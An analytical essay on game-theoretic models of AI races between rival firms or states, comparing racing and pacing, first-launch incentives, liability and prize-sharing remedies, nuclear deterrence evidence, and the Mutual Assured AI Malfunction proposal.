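In both models, the rivals choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety advances at its own constant rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If racing carries a low enough risk, both firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing (advancing only as fast as safety does) are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. For example, suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race and 10 per cent if both pace. Both would then prefer pacing once racing carried a constant risk of more than 10 per cent a year. That preference isn't enough to keep them pacing, because each might still gain by breaking away.

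Under pacing, evenly matched firms stop together at or slightly above the safe level of capability. Because each firm can speed up again if the other pulls ahead, they don't have to give up all their precautions, unlike evenly matched rivals in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximize profit, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

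They also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a longer delay before release makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The two results are compatible because teams that choose only once can use knowledge of the gap only to decide how much safety to give up, while firms that can respond can use it to match a rival that speeds up. Openness is therefore more likely to help North and South if they have time to react to what they see.

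### The argument for a clear lead

If a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, the world would seem to be safer with one responsible side well ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) includes this argument in its case for American policy. It describes two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to have arrived.

Anthropic describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that companies in a neck-and-neck race would release models faster and with fewer checks, and that governments would be reluctant to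 regulate them. It also argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

Much of the paper is about who should lead, which is a separate question from how big the lead should be. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common method for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but they don't show that either country becomes more careful as the gap between them grows. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

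All the leading laboratories in Anthropic's first scenario are American. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the margin that matters is between the top two teams, and a two-year national lead over China doesn't widen the gap between two companies in California. Washington could restrain both companies with less fear of falling behind, and American companies may be less hostile to each other than the two countries are. But the extra safety would then come from regulation, which a national lead makes easier to pass but doesn't guarantee.

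Anthropic argues that a lead would give America more influence in talks with China and more ways to reward cooperation. That seems plausible, but a laggard might refuse to discuss limits until it had caught up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that is far behind keeps racing unless it considers losing control at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

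A lead makes the world safer only if the leader gives some of it up. In Anthropic's first scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so whatever the country has done with its breathing room, it has not used up the lead. (Amodei has since called for slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research can catch up.)

Formal models disagree about what a leader does with its lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader gives up as much of its lead for safety as it can without losing, because it knows the exact gap and only wants to win safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader also pauses, but it can first race some distance past the safe level if the profits justify the risk. In Harris and Vickers' model, the leader works harder than its rival.

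Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the question by having 338 people play a race in pairs. Each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

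When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This fits the argument for a lead, but the evidence is thin. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. The researchers also looked for it after their preregistered predictions had failed. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves became no safer with a bigger lead, and winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers.

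A rival's behaviour had a stronger effect. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same rose by more than 80 per cent. This suggests that a leader's caution or recklessness might spread to its rival. However, the setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Even a leader that uses its lead for safety testing can do so only once. If North stops for three months to test its system, South catches up, and the two are then level at a higher capability than before. The testing may have been worthwhile, but North and South still face the problem of parity, now with more dangerous technology.

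### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that trying to get ahead is more likely to undermine safety than to improve it. Suppose a race doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI is then the best available for only half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study it and use it in safety work before a more capable one replaces it. They would have made less progress on safety by the time they reached each level of capability.

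Supporters of racing reasonably reply that slowing down may delay safety work as well, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and can use them to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models can help, but point out that many of the dangers aren't technical. Better models can't by themselves keep AI away from people who would misuse it, or produce an agreement that stops the loser of a race from starting a war. Legislation and public debate take time that a race doesn't allow.

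They also doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead for the effort to be worthwhile. If capability grows in small steps, the owner of a level-30 system might dominate a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. A rival falling behind can also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. These possibilities weaken Anthropic's first scenario, which depends on keeping a lead of a year or more against a determined state. They don't refute it, because the leader could improve its security, perhaps with the help of its own AI.

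Their claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race depends partly on whether a race has already begun. In July 2025 they thought it hadn't, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. Some of that evidence has weakened. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open models, and that Beijing had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. If a race has started, holding back can no longer prevent it, though either side could still make it worse.

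In their final payoff table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. They warn against reading much into the exact values. The value of 5 also depends on the assumption that the two sides can cooperate successfully, which their opponents doubt.

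Their definition of racing covers both speeding up one's own work and slowing down a rival's, but their safety arguments apply mainly to speeding up. Anthropic's plan relies heavily on slowing China down by restricting its access to chips and American models. In principle, the United States could do that and also slow its own companies, giving safety researchers more time with each generation of AI. Whether this would be safer than parity would depend largely on how China responded, since it might see the restrictions as an attempt to win and try even harder to catch up.

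## The incentive to launch first

Suppose North and South stay evenly matched until each has a finished system that could force terms on the other. Working faster no longer helps either of them, but each still has to decide whether to launch, that is, whether to use its system against a rival that could do the same that day.

### How sure each side must be

The earlier payoffs for waiting and rushing can also describe this choice. If launching alone has a payoff of 8, North should wait only when p, the probability that South will wait, is above 50 per cent. If launching alone has a payoff of 12, launching is worth 2 more than waiting whatever p is, so reassurance from South could not change North's decision, but a change in the payoffs could.

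This calculation assumes that both sides commit at the same moment, but a launch might stop the other side from launching at all. Daniel Ellsberg (1960) assumed that it would when he compared waiting with a nuclear strike in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, so a side that strikes gets the same payoff whatever its opponent was planning. His "critical risk" is the chance of an enemy strike at which waiting and striking are equally good. If peace is worth 10, striking first 8 and being struck first 0, the critical risk is (10 − 8)/(10 − 0), or 20 per cent. To prefer waiting, North would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that South will wait, compared with 50 per cent in the simultaneous game.

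The critical risk rises if being struck first becomes less damaging or striking first becomes less rewarding. If North would still have 4 after a launch by South, the critical risk rises from 20 to 33 per cent. If launching first were also worth only 6, it would be 67 per cent.

Some weapons increase the incentive to strike first. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, because a surprise Soviet attack could destroy them on the ground, but they would make an American first strike much more effective. Moscow would then need less evidence of a coming attack before it preferred to strike, and Washington would be more tempted to strike too. AI that was powerful in attack but easy to disable might have the same effect.

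### When fear feeds on itself

North's estimate of South depends partly on what South thinks of North. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied whether this can turn a small temptation on each side into a war. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so.

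The paper became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. In its main numerical example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or error, and both sides know these chances.

If the chance is 20 per cent for each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. Each can work out that the other will wait, so neither has anything further to fear. If the chance is 80 per cent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these payoffs, the dividing line is 50 per cent. Between players who calculate, fear has no effect on decisions below that line and determines them above it. One dangerous player is enough to make both attack. If South's chance is 80 per cent and North's only 20, North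 attacks in self-defence, and South, foreseeing this, attacks too.

Small risks add up when they recur. Schelling also had the players take turns, with a chance of an irrational attack at each turn. If that chance is 5 per cent for South, the cumulative chance that South attacks passes 50 per cent at its fourteenth turn. North would wait if South had ten turns left, but would attack immediately if South had twenty. By the same reasoning, a pause of several years between evenly matched rivals would need a much lower monthly risk to hold than a pause of a few weeks.

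Fear builds on itself when people act from nervousness instead of calculation. Suppose each side has a 4 per cent chance of launching for its own reasons, and adds half the chance it sees of its rival launching. Each side's chance rises from 4 per cent to 6, then to 7 and 7.5, and settles at 8. If each side adds nine-tenths of its rival's chance instead of half, the chances settle at 40 per cent. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until someone launches.

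The spiral stops if the product of the two reactions is less than one, so a calm rival can steady a jumpy one. If North adds one and a half times South's chance but South adds only half of North's, the product is 0.75, and the chances settle at 40 per cent for North and 24 per cent for South. This is still very dangerous, but neither side is certain to launch.

Warning systems can make even a calm government behave like the nervous householder. A system set to catch more real attacks will also produce more false alarms. A more worried government may sensibly tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes an attack by mistake more likely. Its rival then has good reason to do the same. Both would be safer if both relaxed their systems. In the symmetrical version of Schelling's model, two sides that had to have identical systems would choose to have none.

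An agreement to relax would be hard to enforce, because neither side can see how much evidence the other will demand in a crisis. Schelling thought it more practical for a side to make its own surprise attacks visibly less effective or to buy its opponent better warning equipment. North and South might watch for a surge in electricity use at a data centre or for senior researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Both signs can have innocent explanations, so watching for them would involve the same trade-off between missed launches and false alarms.

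### A prize spent on being early

The sides may also be able to choose when to launch. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) modelled two firms deciding when to adopt an innovation. Each would like to wait until adoption is more profitable, but each also wants to be first. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the threat of preemption leaves both firms equally well off, because competing to be early eliminates the advantage of being first.

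For example, suppose that launching first after t months of testing is worth t, up to a maximum of 10, and that coming second is always worth 4. Without a rival, North would test for ten months. But South would rather launch in month 9 and get 9 than come second and get 4, so North has reason to launch in month 8, and South in month 7. This continues back to month 4, when launching first is worth no more than coming second. North and South each get 4, and the world gets six fewer months of testing than it would have without the rivalry.

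Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can adopt late, as they would prefer, if the gain from preemption is small enough. Suppose a sole launch is worth only 0.7 for each month of testing, perhaps because the other side can copy the system quickly, while a joint launch in month 10 gives each side 8. The choice is then an assurance game played over time. Launching alone in month 9 would be worth only 6.3, so neither side wants to do it if it expects the other to wait. But if each expects the other to launch first, they again move earlier and earlier, and one launches before the end of the sixth month.

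### The suicide region

A launch that goes wrong could be a disaster for both sides. It seems natural to think that a large enough disaster would make them wait. David Tan argues otherwise in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model with five quantities:

- V is the value of working AI.
- π is the chance that the AI works as intended.
- D is the cost of the catastrophe to each side if it doesn't.
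- I is the cost of launching.
- S is the share of V that goes to the side that comes second.

The side that launches, the leader, expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. Each side wants to launch if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. A side therefore launches when V is greater than the preemption threshold, I/((1 − 2S)π).

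Suppose V = 20, π = 0.8, D = 100, I = 8 and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. The leader expects 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and the follower expects −20. Launching first is better by 8, even though both sides would get zero if nobody launched. If D is 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −192 and −200, and launching first is still better by 8. The preemption threshold is 10 in both cases.

A side with no rival to fear would launch only if it expected to gain, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). This threshold is 35 when D is 100 and 260 when D is 1,000. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range between this threshold and the one for a side that faces a rival, because rational rivals in that range launch even though they expect to be worse off than if neither had launched. A bigger catastrophe widens the region without making either side more cautious.

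Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be fired. Waiting is worth roughly zero because the standoff continues and everyone survives. A strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the same numbers, V* is 35, and it rises to 260 when D is 1,000. If π is only 10 per cent, V* is 980 even with D at 100. With the original numbers and V = 20, the payoff for attacking is −12 in both the standoff and the AI race, but the payoff for waiting is 0 in the standoff and −20 in the race.

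The incentive to launch becomes stronger if each side thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose North gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of working but South's only 70 per cent. North would then expect to lose 30 by coming second, but only 28 by launching a system that had no value. It would launch merely to prevent South from doing so, and a larger D would strengthen this incentive. South might just as sincerely believe that its own system is safer. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by frightening people, and might speed it up, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

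### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan suggests two ways to change them. One is a penalty X that only the leader pays, and only if its AI fails. Assuming again that the winner takes everything, the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)X)/π. A planner who counted both sides' losses would launch only when V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 60 in the example with D at 100. The penalty therefore has to be 2D, or 200, to make the leader wait as long as the planner would.

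Tan admits that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty would still help, and a penalty of 40 would raise the threshold from 10 to 20. Tan also recognizes that there might be no court left to collect the penalty. The leader would therefore deposit the money in advance and lose it by launching without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the AI then failed.

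That rule is stricter than the one in Tan's equation, where the leader pays only after a failure. A guaranteed loss of 40 has the same expected cost as a 20 per cent chance of losing 200, so a deposit of 40 would raise the threshold to 60. The remedy may therefore require less money than Tan's formula suggests. It seems better suited to companies than to states, because a regulator can demand a deposit from a company but no authority could easily demand one from North or South. Tan notes that even a leader that had paid might think the money a reasonable price for dominance.

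The other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the prize. In the example, raising the preemption threshold to 60 would require a follower's share of 20/48, or about 42 per cent. A share of one quarter raises the threshold only from 10 to 20, because the leader still gets three times as much as the follower. If the follower gets half, launching first has no advantage at any value of V.

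Tan proposes a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share the gains from AI. A winner with decisive capability might refuse to honour it, which is one reason to consider common ownership from the start.

### When a shared danger restrains both sides

Abraham and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about catastrophe. In their model, a large enough shared cost c turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The figures used earlier were 20 for developing AGI first, 4 for coming second, and a 25 per cent chance of winning at the baseline pace against an accelerating rival. With these figures, a country that doesn't accelerate gives up 4 in expected winnings, whatever its rival does, but avoids c if its rival also stays at the baseline pace. It should therefore hold back if the chance of its rival doing so is greater than 4/c.

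| Shared cost c | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 3 | No level is enough |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 20% |

Each doubling of the danger, c, halves how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it is willing to hold back itself. The required confidence never reaches zero, so a country that was certain its rival would accelerate would accelerate too, however large c was.

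Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, defend a similar view using their opponents' assumptions. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

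If a system could defeat every army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it too. For one country to get such an advantage before others caught up, capabilities would probably have to jump very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling them. Even a system that stayed under control could give a few officials or executives enough power to overthrow their own government. A rival might also attack the project before it was finished.

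They give a country a payoff of 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their printed table seems to list the column player's payoff first.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the country's expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. It should therefore hold back if it thinks p is more than about 11 per cent.

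However, another example in their paper requires much more trust. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build the superintelligence, accepting a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one. It would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not go ahead.

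The 11 and 90 per cent figures differ because the table and the example value racing alone differently. In the table, racing alone is worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint, while in the example it gives a 90 per cent chance of survival. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and domestic tyranny to the 10 per cent risk of losing control. If those raised the total risk to 40 per cent, the United States would need to be only 60 per cent sure that China would also hold back.

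Their argument also depends on governments wanting security more than dominance. If North would rather rule the world than live safely beside South, launching alone might be worth 12 to it and mutual restraint only 10. It would then launch even if it completely trusted South to hold back. Katzke and Futerman can reasonably reply that advocates of racing usually say they want protection from a rival, but a government's aims might change once dominance was within reach.

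### Whether waiting changes the danger

These models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether one side can reduce the chance of catastrophe by waiting. In Tan's equations it can't, because Tan calculates the follower's payoff on the assumption that if North doesn't launch, South will, with a system just as likely to fail.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that if South accelerates, both countries suffer c whatever North does, so c cancels out of North's decision. But if South holds back, North can avoid the catastrophe by holding back as well. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing reduces the danger even when an equally advanced rival races, because the state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely.

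| Model | Effect of North waiting if South goes ahead | Effect if South also waits |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | None | Not included in the launch decision |
| Abraham and colleagues | None | Removes c |
| Roussel and colleagues | Risk falls from 15% to about 12% | Risk falls from about 12% to zero |

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues study countries deciding whether to start a race. Tan models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. This is a fair distinction, but a country can race to build a system and still hesitate to launch it.

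Suppose South would hold back with probability p if North did, and both sides get zero if nobody launches. With V at 20 and D at 100, launching is still worth −12 to North, but waiting is now worth −20(1 − p), so North should wait if p is greater than 40 per cent. If D is 1,000, the threshold falls to 4 per cent. The size of the catastrophe makes no difference in Tan's model because p is zero. If there is even a small chance that South would also wait, a large enough D gives North a reason to wait.

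The 40 per cent is the gain from launching first (8) divided by the expected loss from catastrophe (20). Abraham and colleagues' threshold of 4/c has the same form. On this point, the two models differ only in whether the rival can wait.

Waiting might also be worthwhile if it only delays the launch. Tan assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research, but derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment. If both sides waited until π had risen from 0.8 to 0.9, with V and D still at 20 and 100, the leader's expected payoff would be 0 and the follower's −10. A side with an even chance of being leader or follower would therefore expect −5, compared with −16 if one of them had launched at the start.

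Tan's assumption is most plausible in the last hours before a launch. If North has good evidence that South has already given the order, waiting can't prevent whatever South's system is about to do. With several months left, North can announce that it is waiting, let South check, and still launch later if South doesn't reciprocate. Abraham and colleagues' assumption fits that period better. How much warning each side has may therefore matter more than the size of the catastrophe.

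### What exact parity changes

In Tan's model, exact parity removes the freedom to wait that a leader would have. If North has reliable evidence that South can't launch for another year, it need not fear coming second that year and can wait until V reaches 35. If both can launch now, either will launch once V passes 10. Similarly, in the timing example, if South could not launch before month 8, North could keep testing until just before then, about twice as long as when they were level.

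The extra time runs out as South catches up. Tan expects that a laggard who learns that the leader is about to launch might deploy an unsafe system first to avoid certain defeat. Patent races differ because a firm loses little by giving up. Fudenberg and colleagues found that even an arbitrarily small head start can keep a rival out of such a race if the rival cannot leapfrog the leader.

Parity also allows both sides to attack by surprise, and Schelling found cases where both would be better off if one of them couldn't. Suppose South has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and North a 20 per cent chance, with the payoffs from his earlier example. North would attack in self-defence, South would anticipate this, and both would end up with a payoff of zero. If North couldn't surprise South, it would do better to wait, and the expected payoffs would rise to 0.08 for North and 0.56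 for South.

Katzke and Futerman see one advantage in a close race, since a rival that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack the other's project. But they think both sides would then put nearly all their resources into speed, and neither would have a lead it could use to work on safety.

All these effects come from making the rivals equally able to launch. Making their payoffs after a launch more equal has a different effect. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, if joint arrival changed the payoffs for coming first and second from 20 and 4 to 14 and 10, the gain from accelerating would fall from 4 to 1. With c at 5, each country would then need to be only 20 per cent sure of the other, instead of 80 per cent. An outsider who makes North and South equally able to launch therefore also has to make coming second tolerable, or each will still have a strong reason to launch first.

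## Deterrence between level rivals

Launching first is much less attractive if the victim can still do terrible damage in reply. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this for most of the Cold War, and people who expect North and South to settle into a stable balance usually have that example in mind. Equal arsenals were not enough to create that balance. Each side also needed weapons that would survive an attack and a fair idea of what the other could do. If attacked, it had to be able to tell who was responsible and do more damage in reply than the attacker would accept.

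### Equal arsenals can invite attack

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that a stalemate did not follow automatically once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, as many Western politicians and commentators in the 1950s believed it did. He thought that only the ability to strike back after an attack deters one, and that Washington had confused this with the ability to strike first when it responded to Sputnik, the first satellite, by trying to match Soviet rockets and bombers. A single old bomber could destroy a great many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground, before they could be used to strike back.

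The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had 10,000 warheads with a missile for each, and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack on it.

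He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must be safe and affordable in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its target despite any shelters. If a force has 100 weapons, each with an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, about 33 will destroy their targets. If the enemy finds a way to destroy 90 per cent of the weapons at their bases, only about four will. North and South could have forces of exactly equal size with this weakness, and whichever struck first could expect only about four of the other's weapons to destroy their targets.

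Buying more weapons was a poor remedy. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy an unprotected squadron cost perhaps 16 million. Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed.

He also argued that uncertainty does not deter everyone, because an attacker can watch for weaknesses and choose the moment, while the defender has to be ready all the time. He doubted that any fixed amount of damage is always unacceptable. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, so its leaders might choose a surprise attack if waiting looked even more dangerous.

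No such attack came, but Wohlstetter's warning may still have been sound, because in the following years the United States spent heavily on submarines and sheltered missiles that a surprise attack was much less likely to destroy.

### What could survive an AI attack

A trained AI model is in one respect easier to protect than a bomber, because its owner can copy it and hide the copies. But the copies need chips and electricity to run, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. As the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), nothing can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If North's launch destroyed 95 per cent of South's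 chips, South's surviving model would be as capable as before, but South could run only a twentieth as many copies of it.

Those copies would also need an order to act. South could authorize its AI in advance to retaliate if it lost contact with headquarters, but then a broken cable might start a war. Wohlstetter saw a similar problem with widely dispersed nuclear weapons, since decentralized control made accidents more likely.

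Retaliation deters only if the attacker knows about it beforehand. A state can show that it has missiles without making them much easier to stop. But if it shows that its AI can get into a rival's military networks, the rival can look for the weakness and repair it. North and South might both have powerful means of retaliation that neither could demonstrate without risking their loss, and public test scores would be a poor substitute for a demonstration.

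The attacker could also be hard to identify. Radar and satellites can usually trace a missile to its launch site, but an AI project may fail because of sabotage or an ordinary engineering fault. Hendrycks and colleagues see this ambiguity as useful to a saboteur because it limits the diplomatic fallout. It is a weakness for a state that relies on retaliation. South can't punish an attack it hasn't noticed, and it might punish the wrong country.

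Unacceptable damage is the hardest condition for AI to meet alone. If a launch could give North control of world affairs, losing some data centres might seem a small loss. Nuclear weapons can do damage that hardly any gain would justify, so the best deterrent may be the second strike that nuclear powers already have. Fearon's case for this deterrent depends on the defender having time to protect its forces. South's surviving AI could help by restoring communications or repairing what North's system had broken, but nuclear weapons would still provide most of the deterrence. Two rival companies have no such weapons, and only their governments could make a comparable threat.

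### What nuclear pairs have done

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested whether nuclear weapons have kept the peace by comparing all pairs of states and separating lesser disputes from wars. He found that disputes and wars were both more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both states had them, the odds of war fell steeply, but the states took more risks in lesser disputes.

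An earlier study estimated that pairs of nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013), Bell and Miller found a computational error that had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used methods they considered more appropriate and accounted for each pair's earlier conflicts. They found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars with each other, and were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war, which Bell and Miller attribute to states expanding their interests once they have nuclear weapons.

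Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, object to the comparisons in both studies because most pairs of states have no reason to fight and no prospect of acquiring nuclear weapons, so they can't show what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. The figures below cover 1954 to 2010 and use a conflict scale on which the highest recorded value was 7.

| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Average conflict level |
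|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 0.01 |
| One has them | 1,627 | 0.04 |
| Both have them | 44 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan, once both had them | 1 | 3.54 |

If each pair is weighted by its years in the data, five rivalries account for roughly 85 per cent of the conflict among the 44 nuclear pairs, so these averages may not show that nuclear weapons make states far more quarrelsome. Without those five, the average falls to about 0.04, the same as for pairs with one nuclear state. Removing the worst cases from only one group isn't a fair test, but it shows how much the average depends on a few rivalries. Twenty-five of the nuclear pairs, including Britain and France, had no conflict.

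Even within one rivalry, there are too few wars to compare reliably. India and Pakistan fought three in the 43 years before 1990, the year Bailo and Goldsmith say Pakistan became a nuclear power. At that rate, they would have fought about one and a half in the next 21 years, and they fought one. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, so Bell and Miller's failure to find a significant drop in war is weak evidence that nuclear weapons don't prevent it.

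For a better comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith constructed an artificial non-nuclear counterpart for each of three pairs (India–Pakistan, China–India, and North Korea–United States) by combining data from other pairs that partly resembled it. Only one of the three pairs showed the predicted rise in conventional conflict. *Does the bomb really embolden* also criticizes pooling all the world's pairs. Its reanalysis of Bell and Miller's data finds that the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons is robust, but that their tendency to make states more aggressive is less robust than Bell and Miller claimed.

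Nuclear weapons probably make major war less likely, but nobody has measured by how much with any precision. None of these studies tests the effect of parity. They count the United States and Pakistan as a nuclear pair even though their arsenals are very unequal, so they are evidence about what happens when both states have nuclear weapons, whether or not their arsenals are similar.

### The stability–instability paradox

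Nuclear theorists call Rauchhaus's original pattern of fewer wars but more small conflicts the stability–instability paradox. The political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed in the 1960s that a more stable nuclear balance makes conventional fighting more likely. If neither side expects a border clash to become a nuclear war, both have less reason to avoid the clash.

The standard example is the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan secretly moved a sizable force into mountain posts in Indian-held Kashmir, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. India spent weeks retaking the posts with infantry and air strikes. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, but India avoided crossing the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

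Scholars disagree about why. Bailo and Goldsmith recount that Sumit Ganguly credits Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, while the Indian army chief of the time said political leaders wanted international support. *Conditional restraint* rejects the view that Kargil was a case of nuclear deterrence. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence can't settle the question.

The game theorist Robert Powell explains such wars differently. In his model, a challenger decides how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chances of winning if the war stays limited, but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. On this account, Pakistan could start a small war because the danger of escalation deterred India from using its full conventional strength.

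If nuclear escalation became less likely, Snyder would expect more small wars because they would be safer to fight, while Powell would expect fewer wars like Kargil because the stronger side could respond with full force. Jervis doubted that the stability-instability paradox would hold in practice, since a challenger can never be sure of keeping a limited war under control.

Low-level conflict between nuclear powers may also take forms that the older studies missed. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict, which rivals can wage without fighting openly, and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it. If Snyder was right, secure nuclear forces might make North and South feel free to spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects, confident that neither would start a nuclear war over a ruined experiment.

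### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using that sort of interference as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

They first claim that superintelligence could give its sole owner a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to overturn the nuclear balance. They then argue that a bid for this monopoly threatens other states whether or not the state seeking it keeps control of its superintelligence. If North keeps control, it can impose its will on South, and if North loses control, the system endangers them both. South therefore has reason to intervene even without knowing which outcome is more likely.

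They also argue that disrupting a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. A rival could spy on it, covertly interfere with it, launch open cyberattacks against it or, if all else failed, physically attack its data centres. It could also threaten targets unrelated to AI. Any rival that thought the risk unacceptable could act alone.

All this deters North only if North understands the danger and believes that South is willing to act. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the result to be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that creating it requires no long treaty negotiation.

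The payoffs in the first of the earlier games show how reliable sabotage must be to deter a rush. Waiting together is worth 10 to North, and rushing alone is worth 12. Let s be the chance that South stops a rush, and suppose that a stopped rush is worth 2 to North. North then expects 12 − 10s from rushing, so it should wait if s is above 20 per cent. If North values sole possession at 40 instead of 12, it should wait only if s is above about 79 per cent. Sabotage therefore has to be more reliable to deter a government that expects superintelligence to be more decisive.

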